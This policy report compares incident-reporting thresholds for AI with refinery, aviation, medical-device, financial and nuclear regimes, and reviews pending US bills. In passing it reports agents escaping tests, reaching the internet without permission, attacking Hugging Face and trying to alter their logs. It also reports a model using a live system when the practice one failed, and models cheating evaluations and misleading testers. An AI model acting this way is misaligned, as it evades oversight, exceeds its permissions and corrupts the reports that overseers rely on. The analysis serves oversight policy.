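The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) concluded that a very low rate of personal injuries had misled BP about the risk of such a disaster. A refinery can reduce its injury rate by preventing falls and burns while its pipes grow thinner. In March 2004 a pipe at the BP refinery ruptured and started a fire that did $30 million of damage, and in May a contractor died in a fall. In July the refinery showed a visiting executive its "best ever" injury rate.

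The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker, found that BP had made the same mistake at all five of its US refineries, taking improving injury rates as evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Other companies also measured safety this way. CSB found that the regulator's focus on workplaces with high injury rates had similarly drawn attention away from rarer catastrophes.

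Texas City is strong evidence against the broad version of Heinrich's idea, in which any fall in minor accidents makes a major one less likely, but it doesn't refute a narrower version about small failures of the same kind. Investigators examined 19 startups of the same unit that took place between 2000 and 2005. In most of them, operators had filled the tower above the range of its level gauge, and nobody had treated this as abnormal or investigated it. These startups were much better warnings than the injury rate, but a rule requiring reports only of injuries would have missed them.

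The explosion also supports the rival explanations. BP was already tracking some data relevant to the risk, but the panel found that it "did not understand or accept" what the data indicated. BP combined the results from different refineries before they reached the head of the refining division, so a problem at one refinery was hard to see. After the pipe fire in 2004, BP's own investigators wrote that "bad news is not encouraged" at Texas City. Unlike with many company failures, outsiders learned from this one, because the findings were public. The US Department of Energy (2007), for example, repeated the warning about injury rates in an advisory.

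In AI, too, a low count of the wrong events can be worse than no count. California's annual summary of critical safety incidents, due from 2027, might list none because no model had injured anyone. Legislators could then be falsely reassured, as BP was, even if agents were escaping from tests every week.

Whether small AI failures share causes with large ones probably also depends on the kind of failure. OpenAI's agents were swapping ways to reach the internet in May and attacked Hugging Face in July, so the earlier warning involved the same behaviour. Counting how often chatbots give the wrong date for a concert may not help predict whether agents will break into other companies. Copies of one model are more alike than 19 crews of refinery workers, so a harmless failure by one copy is a better guide to the others, though it may be a worse guide to the next model.

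### Near misses that look like successes

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss that they do hear about. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which luck saved the mission. They rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but significantly differently after the failure.

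In a second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley told only some of them about earlier near misses. Those who were told were more inclined to take the risk.

Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Worrying less can be rational if survival is evidence that the danger was smaller than you thought, but that may not be why these people felt safer. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin later found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated later dangers and took more risks (quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*).

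These experiments used hypothetical decisions. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined real airlines' safety data from 1990 to 2007. Its statistical method compares each airline with its own record at other times, so permanent differences between airlines can't explain the results. The data covered 64 US airlines, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016). Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warnings of danger.

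Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* says that airlines learned from near misses only when these belonged to a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents before. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines jet made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California, ran off it, went through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Similar approaches had worked before, and anyone who judged those landings only by their results would have considered them successes.

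This is a serious problem for AI because there have been few past disasters to make a category of incident look dangerous. If developers had reported every harmless escape in 2025, readers might have concluded that escapes were harmless. A report probably gives better early warning if it estimates how close the event came to disaster, as the nuclear precursor scores do, because readers would find it hard to regard a 1 in 100 chance of core damage as a success.

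Even good data can fit both readings. In one month, equipment at four US airports recorded 40 occasions when aircraft were within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground. Atlanta had the most, with 21, and Memphis the fewest, with five. But Memphis had far fewer encounters between aircraft, so its rate per encounter was nearly four times Atlanta's. No aircraft collided at either airport. Madsen and colleagues ask whether many close encounters mean that an airport is dangerous or that its staff are good at handling aircraft close together, and the counts alone can't show which.

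There is also a practical case for ignoring most small errors. Madsen told Claims Journal that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. If an airline with 1,000 flights a day reported each of those flights, it would send at least 680 reports daily, nearly all about errors that the crew or the aircraft's systems had dealt with.

### How the regimes differ

The reporting regimes differ in early-warning value because they serve different audiences and leave different people to judge what counts.

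| Regime | Main audience | Who judges whether an event qualifies | Are harmless events covered? | What other companies can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Investors | The company | Rarely | The public filing |
| GDPR | The authority and the people affected | The company | Only if they involve personal data | Nothing routinely |
| US aviation, compulsory reports | Accident investigators | The operator, mostly from a fixed list | Yes, if listed | Published investigations |
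| US aviation, voluntary reports to NASA | The aviation industry | The person reporting | Yes | Anonymised reports |
| US automated vehicles | The safety regulator | The company, under a fixed definition | No, there must be a crash | Monthly data, often with the account redacted |
| US nuclear power | The nuclear regulator | The plant, then the regulator | Yes, many equipment failures | The regulator's analysis |
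| California and New York AI laws | State offices | The developer | Only some deception of the developer | At most an anonymised summary |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The AI Office | The developer | Disputed, perhaps serious cybersecurity breaches | Nothing routinely |

Nuclear reporting probably gives the best early warnings, because it covers many harmless failures and the regulator scores the important ones itself. NASA's voluntary system can reveal a hazard that nobody thought to list, but it can't reliably show whether a risk is growing.

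Securities law and the GDPR have almost opposite weaknesses. A filing to investors reaches other companies within days, but it seldom concerns a harmless failure and may not explain the cause. GDPR records cover even minor breaches, but competitors never see them. The state AI laws have both weaknesses. The EU's voluntary code calls for more detail about causes, but the reports go only to the AI Office.

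When a failure keeps recurring, managers may come to see it as routine and therefore immaterial, so this is when it matters most who decides whether it meets the threshold. A fixed list of reportable events leaves less room for this judgment. For example, an airline must report its tenth landing on a taxiway as well as its first.

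## Thresholds that would keep early warnings

A reporting threshold can include some harmless failures without including all of them. Regulators in health, finance, transport and nuclear power already have rules that do this, and legislators could adapt at least five designs for AI.

To compare them, suppose an AI developer detects 1,000 unintended actions by its agents in a year. In 900 of these, an agent broke a rule inside its test environment, for example by editing a file it had been told to leave alone. In 90, an agent did something on an outside system that any member of the public could have done, such as submitting a web form. In the other ten, an agent got past a security control, such as a sandbox or a password. Other developers could learn something from 30 of the 1,000: all ten security bypasses, ten of the outside actions and ten of the broken rules. The other 970 are trivial.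 These numbers are invented, and the useful share at a real developer could be very different.

### Events that always count

The International Health Regulations require governments to notify the World Health Organization of even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or a new subtype of human influenza. Nobody has caught smallpox naturally since 1977, so a single case would show that health officials had been wrong about something important, even if the patient recovered.

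For other events, governments consider whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these apply, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

An AI law could similarly require a report whenever someone copies a frontier model's weights without permission, an agent gets past a security control, or a model tampers with its logs, whether or not anyone comes to harm. Arnold and Llerena agree that developers should report thefts of weights and losses of control before they do harm, but warn against making every report depend on terms as hard to define as "loss of control" and "deception". An engineer can usually establish that an agent used a password nobody gave it without settling whether the company had lost control, which lawyers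 could dispute for months.

This short list would produce ten reports a year at the hypothetical developer. None would be trivial, but the list would miss 20 useful events. Adding every unauthorised action on a live outside system would bring in ten more useful reports and 80 trivial ones.

Lists also have gaps, which the WHO partly fills by asking whether an event is unexpected. Similarly, Arnold and Llerena want AI reporting to be based on which information would most change what the government or the public believes about the risks. That is close to reporting events for their value as early warnings, but the developer would have to judge how surprised it was. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently, so a developer that followed this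 sensible advice could argue that no escape was unexpected.

Even a good list doesn't protect those who report. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries restricted travel from southern Africa.

### Malfunctions that would be dangerous if they recurred

US makers of medical devices must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Suppose a nurse notices that an infusion pump is about to deliver ten times the dose on its display, and disconnects it in time. The manufacturer would have to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning about the malfunction, even though nobody was hurt. FDA guidance treats a malfunction as reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence is not remote.

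Under an AI version of this rule, a developer would report an unintended action if the same model or a similar one would be likely to cause serious harm by repeating it.

Much would depend on how the developer described the action. Anthropic's model submitted incomplete visa applications, which would do little harm however often it happened. But the model also used a live system when the practice one failed, which could be disastrous if the live system controlled a power station. The hypothetical developer might report only its ten break-ins if it described actions narrowly, or all 1,000 actions if it described them so broadly that every broken rule seemed to show a dangerous willingness to ignore limits.

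The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year, which shows how large the volume can get. In a set of about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from September 2019 to December 2022, roughly two-thirds concerned malfunctions, not deaths or injuries. About 71% arrived within 30 days, and 9% took more than six months. The FDA warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified and should not be used on their own to calculate how often a device fails.

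Critics expect the same problem with AI. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who warned that sweeping disclosure rules can burden companies without producing much useful information. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The comparison with medical devices probably exaggerates the danger, because there are thousands of device makers and only a few frontier developers. But agents run so many tasks that a single developer could generate a large number of reports if the wording covered routine misbehaviour.

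### Small events with one cause

Under DORA, the EU's financial-resilience law, a bank generally has to report an IT incident in a critical service as major only if the incident passes two thresholds. Besides the limits of 100,000 clients, 24 hours and €100,000 given earlier, Gomez and colleagues list two other thresholds, which are effects on more than 10% of users and effects in at least two member states.

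Companies must also add up smaller incidents. If two or more within six months have the same apparent root cause and would together count as major, the company must report them. For example, a bank with two million clients might have three failures in its payment service over five months, all caused by the same faulty update. If each affects 40,000 different clients and costs €40,000, none is major alone. Together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000, so the bank has to report them.

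Adding up losses wouldn't work for near misses. The robotaxis' illegal passes of school buses caused no losses, so any number of them would add up to zero. An AI version would have to count events instead. For example, ten unintended actions with the same apparent cause within six months could count as one reportable incident. If the hypothetical developer reported each group of ten once, its 1,000 actions could produce at most 100 reports a year.

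The developer would have to work out the causes of many small failures, which takes time. It could also avoid reporting by attributing ten similar events to ten slightly different causes. A regulator could make such avoidance harder by counting events together whenever one fix would have prevented them all. The regulator would also need to compare incidents across companies, because DORA's rule adds up only one company's incidents. In the earlier example of agents breaking into hotel groups' servers, most of the groups had seen only one break-in.

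### A change in the rate

EU law requires medical device manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of incidents that are too minor to report individually, if the rise could significantly change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. They must specify in advance how they will detect such a rise and over what period. Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar trigger for AI, based on an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. They say no AI framework has one yet.

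Suppose one kind of unintended action happens four times a month on average, and the developer must report any month with ten or more. If the events are independent, chance alone would trigger a report about once in ten years. If the rate doubled to eight a month and stayed there, the first report would come after three or four months on average. If the rate doubled gradually over a year, the chance of a report within that year would be about 74%. A developer that tracked 20 such categories, enough to cover almost all of the 1,000 actions, would have about two false alarms a year.

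The alarm works only if the developer keeps comparing new months with the original rate. A rate that doubles every year rises by only about 19% a quarter. If the developer recalculated what was normal every three months, the alarm would rarely go off, however dangerous its agents became.

The developer must also account for how much its agents are used. The *AV Safety Data Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill on automated vehicles, would require companies to report monthly mileage along with crashes. A frontier developer could report the number of agent tasks or hours.

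Better monitoring can cause a false alarm too, because it reveals failures that were already happening. If every alarm led to an investigation, a developer might prefer not to improve its monitoring. The developer could avoid these false alarms by running the old and new monitors side by side for a few months, so that an analyst could tell a real increase in failures from better detection.

### Safeguards that remain

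The nuclear method of ranking events by their chance of causing core damage needs failure rates that are not available for AI. Since 2023, European aviation authorities have had to use a rougher method, scoring reported occurrences by the worst accident that was likely to follow and by how well the remaining barriers protected against it. An AI law could require a report of any event that left at most one independent safeguard between an AI agent and serious harm.

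The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, includes a version of this for events that left no safeguard at all. It would cover a serious incident that was reasonably likely but was "prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer, such as a third party's conduct or luck. Hugging Face's staff stopped the attack by OpenAI's agents, so this clause could cover any worse damage the staff prevented.

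Suppose most of the hypothetical developer's tests have two safeguards, a sandbox and a gateway that blocks unapproved internet traffic. The 900 broken rules leave both safeguards in place, so none is reportable. The ten break-ins leave only one safeguard or none. The 90 outside actions happened in tests that allowed web access, so no safeguard blocked them. Whether the developer has to report them depends on whether a stray web form counts as a route to serious harm.

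A developer that relied on a sandbox alone would have to report the 900 broken rules too, because each left only one safeguard. This gives the developer a good reason to add a second safeguard, but also a reason to count one safeguard as two. An outside auditor would probably have to check that the safeguards were independent. There is no common scale for such scores yet. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to set their own severity scores for incidents and near misses, and list the subject as an area for future work.

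### The five designs applied to three events

The table assumes that the developer knew about each event when it happened, which was often untrue. The last column refers to the hypothetical developer.

| Design | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications | School-bus violations | Trivial reports a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed events | Yes, from the first known escape | From May with a broad list, not at all with a short one | Yes, if the list includes illegal passes | 0 with a short list, 80 with a broad one |
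| Dangerous if repeated | Probably | Only if the developer describes the failure broadly | Probably | 0 to 970 |
| Ten events with one cause | Yes, probably before the attack | Yes, in August | Yes, around early October | Up to 100 |
| Change in the rate | Yes, if OpenAI had counted the warning signs | Yes, in August | Probably not | About 2 |
| At most one safeguard left | Yes | Depends on which harms count | Probably | 0 to 80 |

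Most of the designs could have led to a report on OpenAI's agents before they attacked Hugging Face. If the forbidden internet access that staff saw around 26 May had been a listed event with a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report it by the end of May, about six weeks before its agents got into Hugging Face. A regulator could then have asked why the agents were online, though it might have done nothing.

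The visa applications are harder to catch early, because only one came before August. A rule that required a report only after ten events or an abnormal rate would have triggered too late to prevent most of them. Only a broad list would clearly have required a report in May, and at the hypothetical developer that list also produces 80 trivial reports a year.

A rate alarm only detects growing risks. It would probably have missed the school-bus problem because the robotaxis seem to have passed stopped buses at a fairly steady rate from the start of the school year. A regulator applying the FDA's test would probably decide that the risk was not remote, especially after the Austin case with a student still in the road. The decision would still be difficult, because human drivers pass stopped buses so often, and kill so few children, that any single pass is very unlikely to be fatal.

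Regulators could combine the designs. The hypothetical developer might send a full report on each of its ten break-ins, and a quarterly table that counted the other 990 actions by type and apparent cause. The table would also flag any cause with ten events and any abnormal rate. If an official needed one day for each full report and two for each table, reviewing them would take 18 days a year. Five such developers would take 90 days, which one full-time employee could manage. Full reports on all 1,000 actions from each of the five would take 5,000 days, or a year's work for more than 20 people.

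Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar compromise, with wide coverage of events where a report takes little effort and narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. They also suggest periodic reports, and a short initial notice when a full report would interfere with stopping the incident. But in a periodic report, a single strange event, such as the visa application in May, might be one line in a quarterly table that nobody looked at closely.

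### Safe harbours

A candid report can hurt the company that writes it because, as Hoefer points out, it may show a plaintiff or prosecutor exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Thierer told Bloomberg Government that reporting could lead to litigation, and that a policy that did so would be unlikely to succeed.

The Future Society's director of US AI governance disagreed in the same article, arguing that a company that takes part in reporting and acts on the lessons has evidence that it behaved reasonably. That should help a company that fixes what it reports, but if a company reported an escape in May and let the same thing happen in July, its report would be strong evidence against it.

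The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, but a victim could still sue over the conduct it describes with evidence obtained independently. Medical device makers have a weaker protection, under which a report to the FDA is not an admission that the device caused harm.

The bill would also stop governments from using the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting rules. Agencies could still use the information to prevent or respond to a risk to public safety, but it isn't clear which preventive actions would count as regulation. If a report showed that a sandbox was unsafe and an agency ordered the developer to replace it, the developer could argue that the agency had broken the law.

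Some proposals are more cautious. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours in a pilot first. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes protection from liability that arises from taking part in reporting. For a voluntary system, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith, which would give them a reason to keep reporting after the first embarrassing incident.

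The White House's task force on advanced AI has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Those limits wouldn't stop private lawsuits or state cases, such as California's against OpenAI.

### Confidential tiers and delayed publication

Details of an unfixed weakness can help attackers as well as engineers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would let only officials with a specific need see incident reports. This would protect the details but also keep them from other developers that may have the same weakness.

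Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI regulator could delay publication in a similar way. If an agent escaped through a flaw in a popular sandbox program, the regulator and the program's maker would get the full report immediately. Other developers would get enough information to protect themselves, and the public would get an account after 90 days. A behaviour learned in training may take longer to remove than a software bug, so the regulator would need the power to extend the delay.

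The FDA's handling of medical device reports shows what can go wrong when reports stay secret indefinitely. To reduce paperwork, the FDA let some manufacturers summarise familiar problems instead of reporting each one, and it kept the summaries out of its main public database. In 2016, manufacturers publicly filed 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions, while almost 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden records. A surgeon who checked the public database would have badly underestimated how often staplers failed.

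The FDA ended that programme in 2019 and published the records, which covered 5.7 million incidents. A newer programme lets manufacturers combine similar malfunctions into quarterly summaries, but the FDA makes those summaries public. Summaries can therefore reduce the workload without hiding a pattern, as long as outsiders can see the totals.

Publication can also improve the investigation. Arnold and Llerena note that much of the best early analysis of the Hugging Face attack came from people outside government, including employees of rival developers, who read OpenAI's public account and asked what it had left out.

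### Proposals from researchers

GovAI's brief of September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to identify who is responsible for an agent.
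5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Only the recommendations on near misses and on training, evaluation and internal use would directly change which events are reportable. The others address problems that a lower threshold would not solve. For example, Hugging Face published its notice without knowing whose agents had attacked it, and some of those agents had tried to alter their logs. The requirement to follow up on fixes might have helped in the Washington air collision, where the Federal Aviation Administration already had years of warnings.

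The recommendation on near misses would need a careful definition to avoid producing too many reports. Wei and Heim count any event that could have caused harm but didn't as a near miss, which might include many of the hypothetical developer's 900 broken rules. The federal guidance uses a narrower test, a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident, but the developer still has to judge what was foreseeable.

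In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo for Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's RAISE Act covers the wrong systems. They point out that a threshold based on training compute can't account for what an agent is allowed to do. They would consider its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Frontier developers might not see such an attack, so Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents.

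Matias and Zhang also warn that training can reward a model for misleading testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this. If so, an investigator can't simply ask a model why it did something and put the answer in the report. They recommend common standards for reporting and analysing incidents, stronger rules on conflicts of interest, and tools that make reporting less work. Such tools would make any of the five designs easier to adopt, since much of the objection to a low threshold is about paperwork.

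The Future Society has proposed a national database with compulsory reporting of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses would be voluntary. This would keep the compulsory category small, but the events most useful as early warnings could still go unreported. When US railways tried voluntary reporting, few companies joined.

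Few countries have a working system to copy. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Pending bills and federal orders

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would make some harmless AI failures reportable.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
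|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those the Commerce Department designates, based on capability or other thresholds | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Harmless events covered | Attempts to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access; theft of weights; serious incidents that only luck or outsiders prevented | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
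| Deadline | 7 days | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Who receives the information | The Commerce Department, which informs congressional leaders and may inform other agencies | The Commerce Department and any state attorney general who opts in; Congress and the president get an anonymised annual summary |

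The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same four critical safety incidents as California's law, but makes a theft of weights or a loss of control reportable even if no one is killed or injured. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack if the model had been trained with enough compute. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and it would let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally capable models with less compute, the bill would cover fewer dangerous models.

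The AI Incident Reporting Act has a broader list and avoids a fixed compute threshold, but it could produce far too many reports. It covers any behaviour that suggests a model is trying to deceive evaluators or get around safeguards, except in a test designed solely to elicit that behaviour. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. One model, supposed to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead. A developer might have to report each such attempt within seven days. Officials could reduce the number of reports by letting developers submit periodic totals for routine cheating and asking for individual reports only when a model got past a security control.

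Neither bill's reporting rules would require the government to share lessons with other developers. The rules also wouldn't have covered the school-bus violations in practice, because both bills target developers of advanced general-purpose models or models that threaten national security or public safety.

Congress is also considering voluntary and specialised systems. *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, from the House Science Committee Republicans, describes a bill that would have NIST set up a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws and failures. Brown reports in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* that a House subcommittee's draft of the 2027 defence bill includes an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme for the Defense Department.

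The White House's order to immediately disclose incidents applies more widely than any of these, at least on paper. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the White House task force called disclosure a national security obligation, but that its statement named no penalty for noncompliance. Until officials define "incident", companies will have to guess which failures the order covers.

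CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 share the same core priorities as the laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's agencies are due to recommend changes to the state's definition of a critical safety incident.

The two federal reporting bills will lapse if they haven't become law by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records that the House referred that bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the other bill, which has sponsors from both parties, went to the same committee and to the Science Committee on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.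 Neither reporting bill had become law by the end of November.
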